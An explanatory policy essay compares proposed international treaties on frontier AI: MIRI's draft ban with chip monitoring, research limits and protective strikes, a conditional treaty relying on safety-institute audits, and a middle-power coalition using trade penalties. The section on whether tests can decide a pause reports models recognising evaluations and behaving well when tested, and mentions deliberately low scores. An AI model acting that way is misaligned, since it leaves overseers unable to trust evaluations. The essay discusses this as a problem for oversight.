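Members would have 120 days to find every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents and put it under monitoring. They would send the CTB a register of these chips and update it every 90 days. Moving any chips would require 14 days' notice and the CTB's approval. Broken chips would count as working until destroyed under supervision, so that nobody could report chips as scrap and then repair them.

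Owners would keep their chips. A large data centre could stay where it was, with monitoring equipment added. The owner of a small cluster would have to move it to a bigger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. If the American government had to take chips, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners.

An appendix to the draft gives a timetable that starts with the largest clusters.

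| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

For every size except the largest, the deadline falls about when a cluster that started training on the first day would reach the ban's threshold. The last row conflicts with Article V, which allows 120 days for clusters of every size, and the appendix is more believable. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

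Governments would start with compulsory reporting and the sales records of chip makers, then look for gaps. Satellites can pick out large data centres by their substations and waste heat. Inspectors could visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody had converted one into a data centre. To find small clusters, the appendix proposes methods closer to police work, such as paying owners to hand in chips and having officers pose as black-market dealers.

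Those methods are much weaker when a government is hiding chips than when it wants to find them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If Chinese officials kept back just 1,000 of them, the chips could perform more than 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, at a site too small for satellites to identify reliably. Scher calls this a weakness of the plan and worries that both superpowers would divert some chips to secret projects before monitoring began.

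New chips should be easier to track. Scher guesses that about three factories make the main processors for nearly all AI chips, so inspectors could record what leaves them. Article VI would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. The Council could also cap total output to stop a member from stockpiling chips and then leaving. China's growing chip industry would need the same treatment.

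Once the chips were in monitored sites, the CTB could use most of the known methods to check what they were computing, from cameras and power meters to re-running a sample of the computations. If it still couldn't tell whether a site was obeying the rules, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Sensitive sites, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, could have less intrusive checks. Neither superpower would sign without this concession, but those sites are also where a government would most likely hide a forbidden run.

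### Each superpower keeps its own inspectors

Article X has the United States and China each verify compliance using their own intelligence agencies, so neither has to rely on the CTB's judgment. The CTB must pass on everything it learns, unfiltered. Members promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other national technical means. The treaty is therefore closer to reciprocal verification than to an international inspectorate, with the CTB as a clearing house for information.

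This partly makes up for the veto over challenge inspections. American inspectors would be at declared Chinese sites continuously and could spot problems there without a Council vote. Inspecting an undeclared site would require one. If the Council approved a challenge inspection, the host would have to admit the team within 24 hours. Each country could face up to 20 of these inspections a year, and both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors.

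Article X also protects whistleblowers by voiding any contract that would keep them silent and requiring members to offer them and their families asylum. These protections would let an American engineer lawfully report a secret American project to China, so they may be the hardest part of the treaty to get through the Senate.

### Restrictions on research

A limit on compute alone would not hold for long. Sixteen unmonitored chips can do about 5 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) in a year. If methods kept improving threefold annually, then after three years a year's work on those chips would achieve what initially took more than 10^25 FLOP, the scale of GPT-4. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. A single discovery can also bring a larger gain than an average year of progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer,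 the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

Article VIII therefore restricts research as well. It covers four kinds of work:

- methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of training across scattered sites, which would help a cheat combine many small clusters
- better ways of making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

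A division of the CTB would sort this work into research that governments must monitor and research that nobody may do. Members could not fund, publish or teach the forbidden research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general. The draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies is much broader, restricting any improvement to the methods behind frontier models and all research into forms of AI other than machine learning.

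To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in firms that used to develop AI. Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also have inspectors track researchers' whereabouts. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because they estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main conferences. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did with Soviet weapons scientists after the Cold War.

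Even so, Scher describes checking the research ban as "one of our big question marks". A large secret project would probably leak, but a project by three people with a new idea and a few ordinary computers might not. Counting researchers also stops working once AI systems do much of the research, because a government would then have to find out what the systems were doing.

An obvious objection to restricting research is that it is censorship. Scher and colleagues agree that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but argue that no other measure would stop progress under the compute limits. They point to American law on nuclear secrets, under which information about weapons is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. That precedent is shaky, because when the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, it dropped the case before the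 Supreme Court could decide whether the law violates freedom of speech.

Governments also did most nuclear weapons research, whereas companies and universities all over the world publish AI research every day. Permitted work would be hard to distinguish from forbidden work. A hospital that found a way to train its diagnostic model with less compute, for example, might have found a way to do the same for any model. But if the drafters are right about how fast methods improve, a treaty that didn't restrict research would have to keep lowering its thresholds until it covered consumer computers, which would intrude on far more people.

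### Protective actions

Members would enforce the ban first through trade, normally refusing to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-parties while selling chips freely among themselves under CTB supervision. A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council found against the member, it could demand extra monitoring, make the member give up chips or call for sanctions.

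Article XII authorises "protective actions". If a member has credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence, or is about to, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council must come first, except in an emergency. The attacker must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop when the threat has gone. It may not annex territory or try to change the government. Other members promise not to treat the attack as aggression or to retaliate.

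Article XII of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is almost identical to MIRI's version, and both allow a single state to strike without asking permission. They differ in how the strike is reviewed afterwards. A majority of the fifteen-member council could rule an American strike disproportionate under the book's draft, but MIRI's requires consensus, so the United States could block the ruling. Under MIRI's draft, a small state could not block a ruling against its own strike, and it would have no remedy if one of the superpowers bombed it by mistake.

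Scher and colleagues argue that governments would consider force anyway, and that spelling out the conditions makes the threat clearer and harder to abuse. As precedents they cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. (Whether international law allows a pre-emptive strike of this kind is disputed.)

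All the targets in these examples were states without nuclear weapons. The threat of a strike might deter a medium-sized country from starting a secret project. It is much less credible between the United States and China, since a strike on a Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, and a promise not to retaliate would be worth little once missiles had landed. The more credible penalty for cheating by either superpower is that the other would resume training.

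### Leaving, and ending the ban

The treaty has no expiry date. A member may leave on the usual "supreme interests" grounds but must give 12 months' notice. During that year, it must hand over or disable all its monitored chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Other members may still take protective actions against it after it leaves. Scher and colleagues say they found no real precedent for conditions this strict.

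The withdrawal terms are meant to rule out an exit like North Korea's from the NPT. A small country might comply with them, if only to avoid an attack. But a superpower that had decided to race to superintelligence would have little reason to give up its chips before leaving. With 100,000 H100s and no inspectors, it could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months, well within the notice period.

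The drafters considered destroying all AI chips, which might force a country that broke the ban to spend a decade rebuilding its industry. They decided that keeping the benefits of existing AI was worth having less warning if a country broke the ban. They also mention placing important data centres in third countries, and remote switches that would let each superpower permanently shut off the other's chips. The switches would make leaving much harder, but they would give each government's main rival control over a large part of its economy.

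The treaty has no article on when the ban would end. In their main text, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for relaxing it, including that alignment research (on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) has a years-long record of solving problems and that there is a consensus that its methods work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single development project that the whole world could monitor. They think this could take decades. Since any amendment needs consensus, either superpower could keep the ban in place after the other thought the danger had passed.

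Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough to solve it may already be too dangerous to use. This is plausible but not decisive, because some systems might be both capable enough to help and safe enough to use. The argument explains why Scher and colleagues would rather prepare for a long halt, which leaders could end early, than for a short one that would have to be extended.

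### A path in six stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all this at once. In another appendix they sketch a path to the treaty, as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

1. The two presidents declare that neither country will be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. Both begin to track chips and fund research on verification.
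2. Senior officials set up secure channels. Each country tells the other once a year, in confidence, about its most consequential AI systems and data centres, and gives notice of large training runs.
3. The two governments negotiate the limits, and set up and test ways of verifying how chips are used.
4. The full treaty takes effect and other states join.
5. Researchers use the halt to work on alignment, while governments deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power.
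6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

By late 2026 the United States and China had carried out parts of the first two stages. They had a dialogue and had agreed to open a channel for incidents, but neither had promised to give notice of training runs or disclose its data centres. The early stages would be worthwhile even if the later ones never came, because counting chips now would support almost any treaty. But they also give a government that expects a chip inventory time to hide some chips first, as Scher points out.

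*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises against going step by step, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues propose stages but would also prefer the full treaty today. They give no dates for the stages, although they warn that each year of delay makes verification harder.

### Costs, power and political will

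The drafters accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities, end the American lead and hurt financial markets. To the objection that this is too much to give up, they reply that people could keep using today's models and that specialised AI could keep improving. These exemptions would preserve many of AI's future benefits if those come mainly from specialised systems for medicine. But Dario Amodei expects the benefits to come from general-purpose models that can do science, and in that case the treaty would postpone most of them for as long as it lasted.

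Scher also admits that the economic stakes are much larger than in earlier treaties. The market for ozone-destroying chemicals was worth roughly $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol, while Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025. Manufacturers of those chemicals could also switch to substitutes, whereas Nvidia has no comparable option.

Critics may also worry that the treaty would concentrate power. Two governments, one of them authoritarian, would decide who may train a model, monitor researchers and control the supply of advanced chips. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because whoever builds an obedient superintelligence first might gain permanent control, and the choice could rest with one to ten people. They propose safeguards such as narrowly written powers and public reporting. Their comparison holds if superintelligence is close, but people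 who think it is distant or impossible would see the treaty as a dangerous concentration of power with no real threat to justify it.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has argued that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands gets harder as the frontier advances, because each capability becomes cheaper to reproduce. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) agrees and concludes that frontier development itself has to stop. Toner's argument is an objection to controls on who may have a given capability, but a much weaker objection to a treaty that prevents anyone from reaching it.

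Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign, and later events have supported this view. Trump says the United States will not be "putting on brakes", and Amodei, who wants a slower pace, calls a halt infeasible. MIRI replies that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or a near miss. As evidence that rivals can unite, it cites wartime alliances such as the one between China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan.

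In most of those cases an enemy army was already advancing. MIRI accepts that the threat from superintelligence is less clear and is not a foreign state, though it expects the danger to become more obvious with time. Wartime alliances also tend to end soon after the fighting does, and this one would have to last for decades while superintelligence did not exist. The longer the halt worked, the harder the alliance would be to maintain, because a new president or party leader could more easily conclude that the danger had never been real.

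## A treaty that restricts development only when risk is judged too high

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let developers keep building larger models as long as public assessors found the risk acceptable, whereas MIRI's draft bans every training run above a fixed limit. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed the treaty in TIME in November 2024, and Scholefield, Barten and colleagues listed its provisions in 2025.

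Barten built on "if-then commitments", which are promises to act if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous capability. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others had recommended these commitments in the journal *Science*. Barten proposed that governments make them to each other.

### What earlier proposals had in common

Before drafting their own treaty, Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals published since 2023. Most would set a compute threshold and revise it regularly, but they disagree about its level and even more about what should happen above it. Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP entirely. Miotti and Wasil would reserve training above 10^24 FLOP for an international consortium. Scholefield and colleagues reject such exemptions, so under their treaty a joint laboratory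 would face the same audits as a company.

Researchers also disagree about whether regulation should depend on proof of safety or proof of danger. Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that a model is safe, ideally by explaining how it reaches its conclusions, though they accept that nobody can do this yet. Luca Righetti assumes that governments will need proof of danger before they act. He suggests designing tests that would convince a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon.

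Most people who propose thresholds want a treaty to enforce them, but others prefer voluntary standards set through existing bodies because they think ratification would take too long. To attract members, the proposals offer joint research, a share of AI's benefits, or trade advantages. Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit sharing and trade advantages the most promising, partly because a study of past treaties found that those on trade or finance with enforcement mechanisms had worked better. However, their own list of provisions includes neither incentive.

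### Who audits and who can order a pause

The treaty relies on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. They would set the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it without a new round of ratification. They or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold, with access to at least some of its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's information security and its governance, meaning its procedures for managing risk and whether its staff take safety seriously.

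The proposal is less clear about who could stop a developer. Scholefield and colleagues say in their abstract that the network of institutes has "authority to pause development", but under their provisions the institutes only determine that a risk is unacceptable, and each state must then make sure that development stops. The difference matters a great deal if a government disagrees with the finding. The proposal also has no voting rule for when the institutes disagree.

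The treaty would have to include the United States and China, and ideally it would cover military models too. Scholefield and colleagues set no rule for non-members. Barten expected that once the most powerful countries had signed, they would want to make sure nobody elsewhere built uncontrollable AI, but he didn't say how.

The institutes have a network, but it is far from filling this role. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU but not China. The network has dropped the word "safety" from its name. It finished its first guidance on testing methods in July 2026.

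### One model, from plan to decision

Suppose the institutes have set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and an American company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s. At a realistic speed, the training run would take almost five months.

The company declares its plan, and the data centre's owner reports how much computing the company uses. This model is far above the threshold, but a smaller developer could dispute whether the treaty covered it. Researchers disagree about whether to count only the main training run or also later training and the computing used to run the model.

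Private auditors then visit the company to check its security and interview its staff, much as the IAEA does when assessing safety culture at a nuclear plant. An auditor might conclude that the security would keep out criminals, while China and the United States argue about whether it would keep out a government.

The training run passes 10^25 FLOP within three days, so the institutes have to act on the plan before the run reaches that threshold. They test the model at intervals they have approved. In practice the American institute would probably do the most intrusive tests, because other countries' institutes may not get the access or the security clearances. China would then have to accept the American results. If a round of tests took two weeks and training continued, the company would use nearly five times the threshold in additional compute during that time. Scholefield and colleagues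 don't specify whether training has to stop during an audit.

The testers then have to interpret the results. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's score. Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is easier than helping a novice make a weapon.

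The institutes may also ask the company for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below an agreed limit. In TIME, Barten gave as an example of an acceptable risk a 0.002% chance per year of losing control of a model, which he described as the standard for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite an American goal for reactors that is five times higher, a 0.01% chance per year of core damage. Engineers can estimate reactor risks from long experience of how pumps and valves fail. Nobody has comparable data on losing control of an AI system, so two competent institutes could reach estimates that differ a thousandfold. The limit also applies to each model separately. If a hundred models each carried an independent risk of 0.002% a year, the chance of losing control of at least one within a decade would be about 2%.

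Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable, and also that states should pause development if the institutes determine that it isn't. A difficult audit will most likely leave the institutes unconvinced either that the risk is acceptable or that it is unacceptable. The company would then have to wait under the first rule but could continue under the second. A treaty would need to choose between these rules, and only the first puts the burden of proof on the developer.

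If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the US government has to halt the training run. The company still has a partly trained model, and the provisions leave open whether it may use that model and what would let training resume. Presumably the company would submit new evidence.

A model that passed could still contribute to mass unemployment, extreme inequality or the gradual loss of human influence. The Existential Risk Observatory left these harms out of the treaty's scope, though it may address them in later work.

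### Whether tests can carry the decision

In a forum discussion of his article, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024), Barten said others would have to answer "the crucial question of when to pause". Britain's AI Security Institute has stated that current tests can't certify a system as safe, and Scholefield and colleagues accept this. That is a problem for the obvious answer, which is to pause when tests show danger.

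Since then the problem has become worse, because models can recognise tests. Rodriguez reported that OpenAI's Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of situations, testers need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model recognised half of the tests and behaved well in those, they would need about 600, which is feasible. If it recognised 99% of them, they would need about 30,000. These figures assume that the model recognises tests at random. If it recognises precisely the tests for the dangerous behaviour, more trials won't help.

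With access to a model's weights, the treaty's auditors could examine its internal activity or retrain it to bring out abilities it wasn't showing, which an ordinary user couldn't do. These methods make hidden capabilities easier to find, but they don't show how the model will behave when it can reliably detect that it isn't being tested.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, reject tests as the main trigger for a pause because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. They would pause all training above a compute threshold and use tests only to adjust it. For example, if developers matched the previous best score on a broad set of tests with a quarter of the compute, regulators could cut the threshold to a quarter of its previous level. Regulators wouldn't have to decide whether any particular model was dangerous.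 A model that deliberately scored badly could still keep the threshold too high. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin to allow for imprecise tests.

This is the better use of tests, but it makes the treaty much less conditional on risk, because a developer would have to stop above the threshold even if its model were safe. As a compromise, states could tighten a compute limit immediately in response to the institutes' findings, but loosen it only if other evidence, such as a long record of safe use, also supported doing so.

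This kind of treaty may also act too late, which is why Scher and colleagues reject pausing later. By the time an audit finds a dangerous capability, the model exists and someone may have copied it. Frequent audits reduce this risk, but only if capabilities emerge gradually enough for an audit to find warning signs before they become dangerous.

### Easier to sign than a ban

Barten argued that many people find a global pause politically unpalatable. He offered no polling, but the logic is reasonable. A government that thinks loss of control is far-fetched can sign expecting the pause never to come, while one that fears it can sign expecting the pause to come soon. Governments would give up little at first by signing, because today's models and specialised systems, such as those for finding medicines, would be unaffected.

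Verifying this kind of treaty would be no easier than verifying a ban. Inspectors would still have to find every large training run, and institutes would also have to look inside the models, which companies guard most closely.

The political appeal has limits too. A reader of the Observatory's summary doubted that the leading states would give up their advantage or accept what they saw as disproportionate burdens, and compared the problem to getting large polluters to cut emissions. In September 2026 Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. He was responding to the British prime minister's proposal for common principles and standards, which was much milder than a treaty that could halt an American training run.

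### Whether states would obey an order to stop

Companies have voluntarily made similar promises, but most are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers on whether they had a policy to halt development when safeguards proved insufficient. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. Meta promised to stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Under that wording, a company could justify releasing a dangerous model because another company had already released one, so a treaty should measure danger in absolute terms.

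Governments can make a company stop quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get permission before letting any foreign national use its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains that the order did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. It did so even though it called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after Anthropic made security pledges, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

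That order covered access to finished models, not training, and it came from the company's own government. A conditional treaty would sometimes require the US government to stop an American company because an international network had found its model too dangerous. Events in Britain suggest how the US government might react. Britain's institute has no legal power to make companies share their models, and in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. An official said this was "because they're American companies", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

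The institute regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). But Britain's AI minister warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). If a close ally can lose access to American models at Washington's request, a Chinese institute could hardly count on getting access.

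A pause would also come when the incentive to violate it was strongest, because the model that triggered it would probably be the most capable anyone had built, and the country that owned it would have the most to gain by carrying on. Finke assumes that states cannot switch off each other's AI development by technical means, so he expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation is a weak restraint on a government that thinks it is about to win a race.

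### When to lift the limits

A developer under a conditional pause needs to know what would let it resume. If the treaty has a fixed limit, every developer needs to know. Finke studies that case. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped training compute, and asks what should allow them to raise the cap in steps. He judges each possible condition by four criteria, in this order of importance:

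- accuracy: whether it tracks the real risk, even when companies try to meet it on paper or opponents try to keep the limits in place
- preservation of sovereignty: whether a government that changes its mind has a plausible way out
- verifiability: whether everyone can tell that someone has met the condition
- precedent: whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully

His grades show that no condition does well on everything.

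| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
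| Conditions specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Ending the limits after a fixed time is simple, but developers who expected them to end could spend that time preparing to race. The medium grade for accuracy seems too high for a condition based on the absence of incidents. Finke himself doubts that a quiet period under the limits would show that development without them was safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. If the limits could end only once a global project included a particular country, that country could keep them in force by staying out.

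Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI. It is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, and the hardest to define. A council of experts could judge it, but governments might not share the council's view of how much risk is acceptable. The parties could instead set specific technical problems to be solved, as mathematicians do when they offer prizes for famous proofs. Finke describes an experiment that shows how such a condition could mislead. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the parties to a treaty had relied on the first result, they would have relaxed its limits too early.

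Finke therefore recommends deferring the choice. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would have to agree to these conditions. If they failed to, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

This gives a government that wants the limits to end a reason to reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that approval by only some parties might be enough, which would help if no single government could block the conditions. A safer default would keep the limits in force until the parties agreed on something else, though fewer governments would sign.

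A fixed cap would also become less restrictive over five years. If training methods improve threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a run at the cap after five years would achieve what would have taken about 240 times as much computing at the start. The parties would therefore have to lower the cap long before they discussed raising it.

### Why four months' notice

Finke would let a member withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, a third of what MIRI requires. He wants members to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of a non-party that was far behind but has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but developers have completed one frontier facility in around four, so he chose four. That is fairly short for a treaty,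 at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

The calculation protects members from an outsider, but much less from each other, because a member that leaves may already have its data centres. MIRI's stricter terms target such a member. If members could reliably detect an outsider's data centre early, they could accept a longer notice period. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

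## A coalition of middle powers without the superpowers

A treaty led by the United States and China can't start until both want it, and as of late 2026 neither has accepted a limit. In a 2025 paper, Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens proposed starting without them. Countries that can't win a race to superintelligence would form a coalition against it, then use trade to make staying outside too costly for the superpowers. Amadori works at ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Anton Leicht's critique of such plans, *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, attributes the paper to ControlAI and Conjecture, an AI company.

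### The Vassal's Wager

Middle powers are countries such as Britain, Japan or Brazil, which have economic and diplomatic weight but no frontier AI industry comparable to the leaders'. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, an earlier paper by the same group, asks what would happen to them in an unrestrained race. It assumes that AI systems eventually do most AI research. The country with the best AI would then also improve it fastest, so its lead would keep growing until no other country could resist it. The race would end with one side dominant, with AI escaping human control, or with a war started by a country that saw it was losing.

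A middle power could side with one superpower and hope that it wins, which the drafters call the "Vassal's Wager". For the bet to succeed, the superpower has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. If those chances were 50%, 50% and 80%, and independent, the bet would succeed one time in five. Even if it did succeed, the middle power would have no recourse if the superpower later ignored its sovereignty.

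The British think tank Chatham House describes a similar strategy more favorably, as full commitment to one superpower's technology in exchange for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. The right description depends on whether AI research produces a lead that nobody can close. If progress levels off first, the paper acknowledges that outcomes are much harder to predict, and an ally might keep enough leverage to protect itself.

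The drafters don't think any middle power could stop the race alone. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding chips or chip-making machines, but the drafters expect the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. They also consider nuclear threats a poor deterrent, because the red lines would be unclear and the threat couldn't be carried out in stages.

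### Trade limits and shared penalties

Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. A superpower outside the coalition might lose access to Dutch chip-making machines and Korean memory chips, and its AI companies might lose customers in every member country.

The trade rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the NPT, which the drafters cite as precedents, are only loosely comparable. Members of those treaties mostly gave up trade in things they could do without or buy from each other, while members of the coalition would give up the best AI services, which non-members sell.

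More severe penalties would follow as a non-member did more dangerous research:

- tighter export controls
- sanctions on particular targets
- broad embargoes
- complete economic isolation

The agreement would define the breach that triggers each response, and all members would respond together. A government planning a forbidden project could then see the penalties in advance. Responding together would also make it harder to retaliate against any one member. If Japan alone stopped selling chip-making materials to American firms, Washington could answer with tariffs on Japanese cars. If thirty countries acted on the same day under the same rule, Washington would have to punish all of them or single out one that could say it was only following the treaty.

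The drafters hope that competition between the superpowers will eventually work in the coalition's favour. If either China or the United States joined, the other would face an embargo from it as well as from the existing members, so each would have a reason to join first. But an embargo would hurt the United States more, because American companies rely heavily on chips from Taiwan, while China has spent years building an industry that can manage without foreign suppliers. Early sanctions could therefore help China catch up, which would make Washington less willing to stop.

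### Rules for members, clues about everyone else

The coalition agreement puts pressure on states but includes no method for verifying a ban. Its drafters leave verification to a separate framework, such as Articles IV to IX of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which limit training, put chips under monitoring and restrict research. The penalties would apply to states that developed dangerous AI outside the framework, but not to states that joined it.

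The members couldn't simply copy those articles, which rely on American and Chinese inspectors. They would need their own inspectorate, independent enough that a superpower could later accept its visits.

Coalition members would also have to rely on satellites, whistleblowers and intelligence to judge what was happening in countries that hadn't let inspectors in. Many likely members get much of their intelligence from the United States, which would be very unlikely to supply evidence against itself. Joint penalties only work if all members agree that a breach took place, and some members would be more likely to dispute the evidence if the penalty were severe.

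### The 20% and 20% rule

The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. Until then, states could sign to show they were willing to act without taking on its obligations. The drafters wanted a coalition large enough to put pressure on a superpower but small enough to form without one.

According to IMF and UN estimates for 2025, world GDP was about $117 trillion and world population was about 8.2 billion. The coalition would therefore need a combined GDP of about $23 trillion and a combined population of about 1.65 billion. The shares below use those estimates, with GDP at market exchange rates.

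| Possible coalition | Share of GDP | Share of population | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| The same six and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| The same six, Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| India, Indonesia and Brazil | 7% | 24% | No |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |

Without the United States and China, about 57% of the world economy and 79% of its people remain, so the coalition would need more than a third of the remaining economy but only a quarter of the remaining population. The population condition would still be harder to meet in practice, because the countries most likely to start such a coalition are rich and not very populous. The six in the first row clear the GDP condition easily but would still need almost 900 million more people. India alone would close that gap. Without India,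 the coalition would need several large developing countries at once, and one of those in the table, Pakistan, is a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

These can be compared with a real grouping. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement on mandatory testing and common standards. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets it out. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission. If her signature counted for the whole EU, the countries the newspaper names would have about 25% of world GDP and 9% of world population. But she can't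 commit member states to an embargo, and neither France nor Britain signed.

The signatories also asked for much less than a ban. They want UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and enable verification, but this doesn't oblige anyone to act. Britain may still take more of a lead. Amadori says that over 70 British politicians want their prime minister to lead an agreement prohibiting superintelligence. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham promised the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead on a global agreement on AI, though that could be far milder than a prohibition.

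The rule is also weak because neither GDP nor population measures power over AI. The six rich members and India could bring the treaty into force without Taiwan, whose chip factories matter more to an AI embargo than most of the members' economies combined. The Montreal Protocol tied entry into force to consumption of the chemicals it restricted. An equivalent rule for AI might require the ratifying states to account for a set share of the world's production of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

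### Could a member claim self-defence?

As its most extreme measure, the coalition would recognise the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and members could then claim a right to defend themselves. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, but Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has acted.

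Read literally, this leaves no room for striking first, but many governments and lawyers accept that a state may act against an imminent attack. They usually start from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", leaving no choice of means and no time to deliberate. A UN panel restated the idea in 2004, saying that the threatened attack must be imminent, that nothing else must be able to prevent it, and that the response must be proportionate. A state facing a more distant danger has to go to the Security Council.

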